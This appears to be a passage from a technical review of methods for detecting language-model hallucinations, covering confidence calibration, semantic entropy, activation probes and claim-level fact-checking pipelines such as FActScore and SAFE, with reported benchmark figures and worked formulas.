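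Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually lay near 50%. Adding twenty examples mainly improved calibration and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Showing the model several of its own samples first also helped. For example, the prompt asks who the third president of the United States was, lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson (twice), John Adams and George Washington as "brainstormed ideas", and then asks whether Monroe is correct. This worked well for short answers but less well for computer code and mathematical word problems. Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, perhaps because a model tends to rate an answer it has just produced as plausible.

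Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, before seeing any proposed answer. They sampled thirty answers to each training question and used the share that were correct as the target. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions had an AUROC of 86.4% on new trivia questions, but only 62.4% on mathematical word problems and 60.6% on a story-completion test. Much of what the model had learned was specific to trivia, since training on more kinds of task narrowed the gap.

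Chatbot users cannot see P(True), but they can ask the chatbot how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that stated confidence and token probabilities are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Stated confidence tends to be much too high. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared the two on the same answers and found that average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, answered 15.7% of the questions correctly. Its expected calibration error was 50 points with token probabilities and 78 points with stated confidence.

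These are mostly small models on hard questions, which leave a lot of room for overconfidence, but the pattern recurs elsewhere. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Because these scores hardly vary, they cannot be used to rank answers. Models may report such high confidence because they imitate how people express confidence in the training text, an explanation that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* draws from earlier experiments.

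*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) points out that earlier studies disagree on whether token probabilities are better than stated confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, while Ni and colleagues (2024) found token confidence better for less common questions. Which signal looks better can depend on how researchers measure it, even for the same answers.

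Training can also change the confidence a model reports. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes models with a version of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). If a model is right two times in three, always reporting 100% gives an average score of 0.33, while always reporting 67% gives 0.22, the lowest possible average for a fixed probability. Training to minimize the score therefore encourages the model to report probabilities that match its accuracy, but it requires a training set with known answers.

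### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers vary in meaning, so rewordings of the same answer don't count as disagreement. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it further in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

To compute semantic entropy, a program samples several answers to the same question, typically ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other, which an entailment model or a general language model checks. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" and "The capital of France is Paris" entail each other. The program attaches the question to each answer before the check because the word "Paris" alone entails nothing. It compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new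 group if none matches.

The third step adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals so that they sum to 1. The semantic entropy is then the entropy over the groups *c*:

SE = −Σ P(*c*) log P(*c*)

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is instead "It's Paris", the first two have the same meaning and form one group with probability 0.9, so the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

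A discrete version needs no token probabilities. It uses the share of samples in each group as the group's probability, which makes it a black-box method. Suppose ten answers fall into groups of five, three and two. The semantic entropy is

−(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats.

Semantic entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and reaches its maximum of log 10, or 2.30, if all ten differ in meaning. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer. When the answers split into groups of five, three and two, an answer from the group of five and one from the group of two both get 1.03, whereas SelfCheckGPT would normally rate the second as more suspicious.

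The two papers also use different formulas for the last step. The 2023 formula averages −log P(*c*) over the groups, weighting them equally, while the 2024 formula weights each group by its probability. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the 2023 formula gives 1.20 nats and the 2024 formula gives 0.33, so scores from the two aren't comparable.

### How well it works

The 2023 experiments used OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 83% on TriviaQA and 77% on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage. Ten samples for a TriviaQA question contained 3.9 distinct meanings on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 79% on TriviaQA, but only 66% on CoQA. To check the grouping, the researchers labelled 300 generated answers by hand and found that the entailment model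 was 92.7% accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5% accurate on CoQA. Sampling worked best at a temperature of 0.5, because lower settings produced too little variety and higher ones too many errors.

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues used a broader test, with 400 questions each from datasets covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real search queries (NQ-Open) and elementary mathematics (SVAMP). They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. Three sizes of Llama 2 Chat, two of Falcon and one of Mistral answered in full sentences. For each question, the researchers drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and one answer at 0.1. GPT-4 marked the answer at 0.1 as right or wrong against the answer key.

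Averaged over the thirty combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.8% for P(True) with worked examples, 69.1% for ordinary entropy over token sequences and 68.7% for a classifier trained on the model's activations. The discrete version of semantic entropy performed about as well as the full one. The ten-point gap between semantic and ordinary entropy is the clearest evidence that phrasing had been obscuring the signal, because the two differ mainly in whether answers are grouped by meaning. But P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest it might become more competitive in very capable models. None of the six models is recent, so the size of semantic entropy's lead may have changed.

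Grouping can also fail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. Whether the difference matters depends on what the user wanted to know.

Farquhar and colleagues target only scattered errors and state that their method "does not guarantee factuality". Their tests nevertheless count every wrong answer, including repeated errors that the method cannot detect, so they treat their figures as a lower bound on how well it detects scattered errors.

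They also argue that scattered errors must be a major category, since semantic entropy beat a trained classifier that could in principle detect other kinds. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the classifier had only 400 training examples per dataset and may have lost for that reason.

### Longer answers

A biography contains many claims, and two samples may cover different parts of a life without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a language model split each biography into individual claims and, for each claim, write six questions it could answer. The original model answered each question three times. The researchers then computed the discrete semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, and averaged it over the six questions.

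They tested this on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either an adapted P(True) or simply asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. When a system refused the most doubtful 20% of questions, its accuracy on the rest was slightly higher with P(True), but with so few people and claims, that difference could easily be noise. Most of the method's errors came from generated questions that did not address the main point of the claim. The method also takes a lot of computation, since eighteen answers for each of about seven claims add up to nearly 130 extra answers for one short biography.

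*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a version that skips the questions and so takes less computation. It draws 25 samples, uses an entailment model to judge whether each one supports, contradicts or leaves open the claim, and computes the entropy of the verdicts. Unlike the original method, this version can't distinguish unanimous contradiction from unanimous support, because the entropy is 0 in both cases. SelfCheckGPT would flag a claim that all 25 samples contradict.

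### Later corrections

Ten samples are too few to show every meaning a model might produce, so the discrete version tends to underestimate entropy. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten meanings, the true entropy is 2.30 nats, but ten samples will usually repeat some meanings and miss others, and the estimate averages about 1.8. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how many meanings remain unseen. Among the semantic entropy estimators, including the one that uses token probabilities, the corrected version ranked first at detecting wrong answers. The estimated number of meanings alone also beat many of the more complicated methods. In the 2023 experiments, the plain count came second to entropy, so the adjustment for unseen meanings may explain the better result.

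Researchers also use the name "semantic entropy" for different procedures. *OpenHalDet* keeps the two-way entailment check but replaces the entailment model. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* drops entailment and groups answers whose numerical representations have a similarity above 0.75. This makes the method usable across languages, but it may group contradictory answers together, because sentences that differ only in a name or a date can have very similar representations.

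A more serious problem is that chat models give less varied answers than the base models they come from. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, using two versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1% of the questions with the base model and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version, and the average entropy dropped from 2.16 to 0.83 nats. The answers were grouped by overlapping words rather than entailment, so many of the base model's separate groups are probably rewordings of the same answer. Even so, the tuned model's entropy was 0 on more than a quarter of the questions, and on those the score could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

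*The Alignment Tax* attributes this loss of variety to the tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) disputes that because it found that base models also converge on the same answers under certain prompts. On this view, tuning reveals and amplifies an existing tendency. The cause matters to anyone who hopes to restore the variety by changing the tuning, but a detector has to work with the same uniform answers either way.

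Rewording the question restores some of the variation in a tuned model's answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put five open-ended survey questions, such as the most important problem facing the country, to four tuned models 200 times each. Changing the prompt's punctuation or spacing added only 0.01 nats to the entropy of the answers, while paraphrasing it added 0.98 on average. Samples from one fixed prompt can therefore understate how unstable a model's answer is, which fits the gains from rewording in *SAC3*. The experiment does not show that the extra variation would expose errors, because survey questions have no single right answer.

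Semantic entropy also has a theoretical limit. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) divides total uncertainty into two parts: the spread of answers within one model, and the divergence between that model and others that would fit the training data equally well. Semantic entropy measures only the first. A model that gives Sydney as Australia's capital 97% of the time has low entropy, even if most equally plausible models would say Canberra. Estimating the second part requires several models or an approximation of them, which takes much more computation.

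Some newer detectors therefore combine semantic entropy with other features. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of 59.5%, while a detector that combined it with thirty other features, including consistency under paraphrase, reached 82.5% in its best run. The comparison comes from the combined detector's own developers, but 59.5% is well below the 79% reported in *Nature*, and users cannot assume that the *Nature* figure will hold for new questions and models.

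## Reading the model's internal activations

White-box detectors read a model's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to token probabilities. The model computes these values anyway, so it doesn't have to generate extra answers for the detector. But nobody knows in advance what the values mean, so researchers have to train a classifier to interpret them, and the classifier can easily learn to detect something other than hallucination.

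### From an activation to a score

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn recalculates the list, drawing on the tokens that came before. The list that a layer produces for a token is called an activation. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token in each, so the activations for a twenty-token answer contain about 2.6 million numbers.

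A probe is a small classifier trained on these activations. To build one, researchers label a set of statements or answers as true or false, run each through the model, and record the activation at a chosen layer and token. They usually choose the last token because its activation can reflect the whole text. In "She was born in Leeds", the activation for "She" contains nothing about Leeds, because each activation depends only on the current and earlier tokens. The researchers then train the classifier to predict the labels from the activations, without changing the language model. To score a new answer, they record the activation at the same layer and token position and apply the classifier.

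The simplest version is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation *a* by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

p = σ(θ · *a* + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Here θ is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, the weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −1, and b was 0.1. The total would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.9, which gives a 71% probability that the statement is true. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far the activation lies along it. If a linear probe works, the information is therefore fairly easy to extract.

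### Probes trained on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built SAPLMA, a probe that newer papers still use as a baseline. They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true to predict what comes next. For example, a writer may well follow "The sun orbits the Earth" by explaining that this is an old misconception, but is more likely to follow "The Earth orbits the sun" with something about other planets.

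A model whose activations indicate whether a statement is true can still write falsehoods, because it generates one token at a time and cannot revise earlier ones. In one published example, a sentence begins "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the sentence can no longer be completed correctly, and the model writes "Niger". A probe that reads the activation after the last word might detect the error even though the model could no longer avoid it.

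To train SAPLMA, Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements on six topics, about half of them true. Most came from tables. A true statement used the value from the right row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1"), and a false one used a value from another row ("34"). They trained the classifier, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With activations from the language model's best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54% with representations from BERT, an older language model, so the wording alone gave little indication of whether a statement was true.

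SAPLMA also avoided some of the problems with token probabilities. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability about 18,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", presumably because the first sentence is shorter and more familiar. SAPLMA scored the false sentence 0.03 and the true one 0.62.

However, OPT had only read these statements. When SAPLMA was tested on 245 factual claims that OPT wrote itself, its accuracy fell to between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. Part of the problem was the threshold, since SAPLMA classed about 70% of the claims as true when only 49% were. Azaria and Mitchell used some of the claims to choose a better threshold, which raised accuracy on the rest to between 65% and 71%.

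### Probes that need no truth labels

Labels limit training to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced them with a rule of logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), takes a yes-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes one version answered "yes" and one answered "no". Exactly one is true, so the probe's probabilities for the two, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. Training minimises

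loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

averaged over the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, the researchers subtract the average "yes" activation from the "yes" versions and the average "no" activation from the others, so that the probe cannot simply learn which word came last.

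CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. The models' own answers, adjusted for any bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a linear classifier trained with labels averaged 83.7%. To test the effect of misleading prompts, Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%.

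These figures slightly overstate the method's accuracy. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. CCS reached just 62% accuracy on GPT-J, the only model they tested that is built like today's chatbots.

Semantic entropy probes also avoid truth labels. Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, computed semantic entropy for a set of training questions by sampling, then trained linear probes to predict from a single activation whether the entropy was high or low. The probes need no samples for a new question, which avoids most of the computation that semantic entropy requires. But even a perfect probe would miss errors that the model repeats across samples, as semantic entropy itself does.

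### Which tokens hold the signal

A single score for a long answer does not show where the error is. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. They got the labels from a language model with web search, which checked the names, dates and citations in long answers and marked the unsupported ones. A chatbot could use such a probe to highlight a doubtful citation while it is still writing the answer. Entities are practical to label because an invented name occupies definite tokens, whereas a mistake in reasoning has no such obvious location.

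The choice of token also matters for short answers. Orgad and colleagues, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), found that information about correctness is concentrated in the tokens that state the answer, such as "Canberra" in a full sentence about Australia's capital. Probes worked better on those tokens than at the end of the response. But this method requires locating the answer tokens first, and their position varies.

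*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) introduces LOTUS, a detector that summarises the activations of every token in the answer across nine middle layers. For each number in the activations, LOTUS records the highest value in the answer, the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the same percentiles for the change from one layer to the next. It compresses these records to 896 numbers and passes them to a classifier. On four question sets and two open models, its AUROC ranged from 79% to 92%.

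*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) explains part of this signal. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Some features were active when the model read the name of a person, film or other entity it could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" features could make a chat model refuse questions about well-known entities, and strengthening the "known" ones could make it invent facts about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss.

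This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the features affect what the model does. But they track whether a name is familiar, not whether a claim is true, so a model can recognise a footballer and still get his birthplace wrong.

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, propose that hallucinations cluster at the boundary between questions a model reliably answers correctly and questions it reliably declines to answer. Near this boundary, a small disturbance should change the answer. They swap words in the input or add random noise to the activations, and train the probe with a penalty whenever its confidence rises as the disturbance grows. On TriviaQA with Llama 2 7B, this raised AUC-PR from 76% for an ordinary probe to 83%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, it rose only from 33.6% to 33.8%. Because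 the training forces confidence to fall as the disturbance grows, that fall is not evidence for the boundary theory.

### Truth, or something that goes with it

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups of training examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that this may be something other than truth. They rebuilt SAPLMA on LLaMA 30B and at first got similarly good results, with 81% to 83% accuracy on scientific facts that the probe had not trained on. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A score this far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that the probes often responded to the original content and ignored the "not".

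When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs of plain and negated sentences, it achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, it gave the plain sentences an average probability of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, although only about half of each group were true. The probe had learned to detect negation, which satisfies the loss just as well as truth does. Subtracting the group averages was supposed to prevent this but did not help. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that even when the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two versions, the next most prominent one may not be knowledge either.

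Better training data would fix some of these failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it can fix them all. To label a statement, people must already agree on whether it is true. In a dataset of such statements, "true" largely coincides with "commonly believed", "found in textbooks" and "easy to verify online", so a probe that learned any of these would score well. A probe that learned "commonly believed" could then miss hallucinations that repeat popular misconceptions.

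Levinstein and Herrmann distinguish between information that a probe can extract and information that the model uses. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about whether stocks will rise or fall. A forecaster could make accurate predictions by reversing his advice, but those predictions would not be the uncle's opinions. Similarly, an accurate probe does not show that the model holds a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether models have beliefs as an open empirical question. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) builds on their work by proposing conditions that a belief-like representation should meet.

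The main reply comes from *Truth is Universal* (2024), which accepts that SAPLMA fails on negation but points out that its classifier was trained only on affirmative statements. The paper also cites other work as evidence that models do represent truth along a linear direction. This answers only part of the objection, because Levinstein and Herrmann also trained probes on all the affirmative statements plus 550 negated ones about companies, and those probes still reached only 53% to 60% accuracy on negated scientific facts. More varied examples might have worked better, but negated statements about one topic were not enough for the probes to handle negation in another.

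A detector can rely on a correlate of truth, provided that the correlation still holds for the questions users ask. There is strong evidence that simple probes don't meet this condition. In *When Answers Stray from Questions*, Yao, Feng and Xia (2026) tested SAPLMA on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They trained one version on BioASQ and another on three general question sets. The table gives the AUROC for both versions and for their own method, which they trained only on the general sets.

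| Model | SAPLMA, trained on BioASQ | SAPLMA, trained on general questions | Yao and colleagues' method, trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 76% | 59% | 72% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 79% | 57% | 76% |
| Qwen3 14B | 82% | 55% | 77% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 83% | 64% | 78% |

The new method records one activation at the end of the question, *q*, and one at the end of the answer, *a*. It then removes the part of the answer's activation that points in the same direction as the question's:

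v = *a* − ((*a* · *q*) / |*q*|²) *q*

For example, if *q* is (2, 0) and *a* is (3, 4), the formula leaves (0, 4). Yao and colleagues found that the part they removed changed most between the general and the biomedical questions. An ordinary probe apparently relies on features of the topic, which mislead it when the topic changes. Removing these features recovers most of the lost performance on BioASQ, the only new subject they tested.

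Probes can also score well by recognising which questions are hard. If a model usually gets questions about obscure rivers wrong, a probe can predict errors from the subject alone, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Sharma and colleagues therefore computed a second AUROC that compares only answers to the same question. On TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5 7B, HARP, an earlier probe, scored 78% on the first AUROC and 68% on the second. LOTUS dropped less, from 88% to 82%, so most of its signal concerns the individual answer. Sharma and colleagues also warn that results can be too high when different answers to the same question appear in both the training and the test data.

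A probe trained on one model also does not work well on another without adjustment, because each model arranges its activations differently. When Sharma and colleagues applied a LOTUS classifier to a model it had not been trained on, AUROC fell to between 44% and 64%. They then ran the same unlabelled answers through both models and learned a mapping between the two sets of activations. This raised AUROC to between 77% and 87%, within about six points of a detector trained on the new model.

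### Using one model to read another's text

All these detectors need the activations of the model that wrote the answer, which the providers of closed models do not release. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, instead give a small open model the source document, the question and the closed model's answer, and train a classifier on the small model's activations as it processes them. One such proxy can check text from any number of chatbots.

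Singh and colleagues tried seven proxies with between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries based on supplied documents, the best version of each reached an AUROC of 81% to 84%. The reported AUROC for ReDeEP, a white-box detector that needs access to the writing model, is 73% to 75%. The proxies did less well on LLM-AggreFact, which they had not trained on. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hallucinated and on sound answers) was 67% to 70%, compared with 75% for MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to document length, because they had cut the training documents to 1,200 characters and those in LLM-AggreFact averaged about 3,000. Between six and nine of the signals, depending on the proxy, also reversed direction, so that a value that had indicated a hallucination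 now indicated a sound answer.

A detector that reads one model's activations on another model's text cannot measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the text. When a model processes its own text after the same prompt, it reproduces the activations it had while writing, but a different model produces its own. If GPT-4 nearly generated a different date, the finished sentence may not show it.

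The features suggest that the system mainly compares the answer with the source document. Two of them accounted for over 88% of the importance in one of the component classifiers: how much the proxy attends to the document as it reads the answer, and how widely it spreads that attention across the text. Another feature is the score from a separate hallucination detector, so the system does not rely on activations alone. The size of the proxy made little difference on RAGTruth, where the 0.5-billion-parameter model came within about one point of the best. This fits a task that is mainly comparison, since a detector that relied on the proxy's stored knowledge should benefit more from a larger model.

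A proxy model can also score text without a source document, but then it relies only on its own knowledge and its estimate of which words are likely. The *HalluEntity* experiments used Focus this way to score biographies generated by ChatGPT. An obscure but correct fact may look as unfamiliar to the proxy as an invented one.

When the proxy is given a document, it mainly tests whether an answer is faithful to that document, so an answer that repeats an error in the document should pass. Singh and colleagues also claim that the method works equally well whichever model wrote the text, but their evidence is weak. The processed dataset did not record which model wrote each answer, so their comparison of six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, used artificial groups of 377 answers each.

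## Checking claims against documents and search results

Sampling, token probabilities and probes all rely on signals from the model itself, so they tend to miss a mistake that the model makes confidently every time. Outside evidence, such as a reliable source that gives a different date, can expose such a mistake however confident the model is. Long answers are harder to check because they contain dozens of statements, and each needs its own evidence. Most systems split the answer into claims, rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, retrieve evidence, judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and combine the verdicts.

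### One answer through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about Marie Curie and it replies: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the Chemistry prize in 1910." Everything is right except the last date, which should be 1911.

A language model first splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. There are four here: the birthplace, the birth year, the Physics prize and the Chemistry prize. If the model shortens the last claim to "She won the Chemistry prize", it drops the error before the check begins. Splitting too finely also distorts the result, because it adds trivial claims such as "She won a prize", which are true and raise the score.

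Recent systems seldom misstate the answer at this step. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims from 15 answers and found one factual distortion and three omissions. *VetScore* (2026), an evaluator for answers about animal health, had problems in 11 of 120 passages. Correcting these problems by hand changed the scores by an average of 0.006 across all 120 passages.

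The program then rewrites each claim so that it can be understood on its own. For example, "She won the Chemistry prize in 1910" becomes "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910". If the program writes only "Curie", a search may return a page about her husband Pierre, who was born in Paris, and the correct claim that she was born in Warsaw will fail. After this step, 13 of the 410 claims in the hand check still couldn't be understood without the surrounding text.

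The next step is to retrieve evidence, either from a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or from a search engine. If the passages retrieved for the claim about Curie's Physics prize describe only her childhood, they do not support the claim, even though it is true. Many systems give such a claim the same label as a false one.

A language model or an entailment model then compares each claim with its evidence. A passage that gives 1911 contradicts the claim about 1910, but a weak model may accept the claim because the name and the prize match.

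Finally, the program combines the verdicts. Three of the four claims are correct, so the answer scores 75%. *DeepFact* (2026), which compares fact-checkers on research reports, uses a stricter rule, under which one contradicted claim makes the whole sentence count as contradicted. By that rule, one of the two sentences about Curie passes. Both methods ignore how much an error matters, so a wrong prize date counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

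### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, established the claim as the usual unit. They had found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so a single verdict per sentence would have hidden a lot. The score for an answer *y* is

f(*y*) = supported claims in *y* / all claims in *y*

and a model's FActScore is the average over the questions it does not decline. "Supported" means supported by a chosen source, which in their tests was English Wikipedia.

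One study had InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which searches the web before it answers, write biographies of 183 people. A language model listed the claims in each biography, annotators corrected the list, and fact-checkers looked up every claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two fact-checkers labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. On average, 42.5% of the claims in a biography were supported for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity. Perplexity gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so the presence of a citation did not indicate that a sentence was accurate.

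To avoid the $4 cost of checking each biography by hand, Min and colleagues automated the process. Their program retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. The paper reports an error rate below 2%, which is the difference between the automatic and human scores for a whole system, using the best variant for each system. Individual verdicts were much less reliable. On ChatGPT's biographies, the variant with the smallest difference (0.4 points) combined a small Llama model with a second check on how likely each word of the claim was, given Wikipedia's text. Its F1 score for finding unsupported claims, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 71%. Using ChatGPT as the judge raised the F1 score to 80% but overrated the biographies by 6.8 points, because most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported claims. The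 Llama variant made mistakes in both directions, and they largely cancelled out. An evaluator can therefore rank models well but be unreliable at identifying which sentences in an answer are wrong.

Min and colleagues also examined 30 of the ChatGPT judge's mistakes. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence, and in another 17%, other passages distracted the judge. Only 3% were wrong verdicts on the right passage. Most of the mistakes came from retrieval, but checking claims against retrieved passages still worked better than sampling. With the same small Llama model as the judge, F1 on ChatGPT's biographies was 62% with retrieved passages and 48% with a version of SelfCheckGPT. Manakul and colleagues had likewise improved their detector by replacing the samples with a Wikipedia paragraph.

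SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), replaced Wikipedia with Google Search. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, discards irrelevant claims, runs five searches by default and then decides whether the results support the claim. It also addresses a loophole in FActScore, under which a model can score 100% by stating one safe fact. SAFE sets a target number of correct claims, K. With S supported claims out of T,

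precision P = S/T, recall R = min(1, S/K), and F1@K = 2PR/(P + R).

The answer about Curie has a precision of 0.75. With K set to 20, its recall is 3/20, or 0.15, and its F1@20 is 0.25. The choice of K greatly affects the score. Bang and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178 in SAFE's original tests.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two evaluators' verdicts with the majority verdict of three annotators on 786 claims from biographies. Unlike Min and colleagues' fact-checkers, these annotators could search the whole internet. The table includes Zhao and colleagues' own evaluator, BAFE.

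| Evaluator | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's figure is lower partly because it checks claims only against the subject's own Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for the claims that fail. It did better than SAFE with far fewer searches, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's extra results were often duplicates or distractions. The times are for processing one claim after another, so running the searches in parallel would be faster.

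### Cheaper pipelines and a critical audit

VeriScore (2024), now a common successor to SAFE, extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence and makes them self-contained in the same step. Later systems are mostly designed to need fewer searches. VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and checks the claims in batches, and FastFact uses the judge model's stored knowledge instead of searching where possible. EAVer (2026) trains one model to run the whole process. The model groups related claims, searches only for those where its confidence is low, and keeps the evidence for reuse.

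In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) question whether every sentence needs splitting. Their program maps the connections a sentence makes between people, places and things. If the map is compact and in one piece, the judge checks the whole sentence. Otherwise, it checks each connection separately and runs a new search for any that the evidence does not settle.

They compared five systems on three sets of long answers. Coverage is the share of sentences that received a verdict. Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported sentences equal weight, so guessing gives 50%. All the systems used GPT-4o-mini except VeriFastScore, which has its own fixed set-up. The last two columns are averages per answer on the largest set.

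| System | Coverage | Balanced accuracy | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 96% | 53.5% | 125 | 94 |
| VeriScore | 74% | 64.5% | 45 | 34 |
| VeriFastScore | 88% | 58.4% | 57 | 20 |
| FastFact | 44% | 59.1% | 23 | 5 |
| ElementCheck | 81% | 64.8% | 26 | 21 |

SAFE's 53.5% is far below the 84.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured, but the texts differ, and Wang and colleagues had to convert SAFE's verdicts on claims into verdicts on sentences, which may have lowered its accuracy. Plain agreement can also be high when most statements are true, even if a checker misses many of the false ones. When Wang and colleagues switched off ElementCheck's second search and its sorting of sentences into simple and complex, 79% of its verdicts were right, but it caught only 16% of the unsupported sentences. Searching again for the doubtful parts raised the share caught to 52%. Doubling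 the number of search results without a second search lowered it from 16% to 11%.

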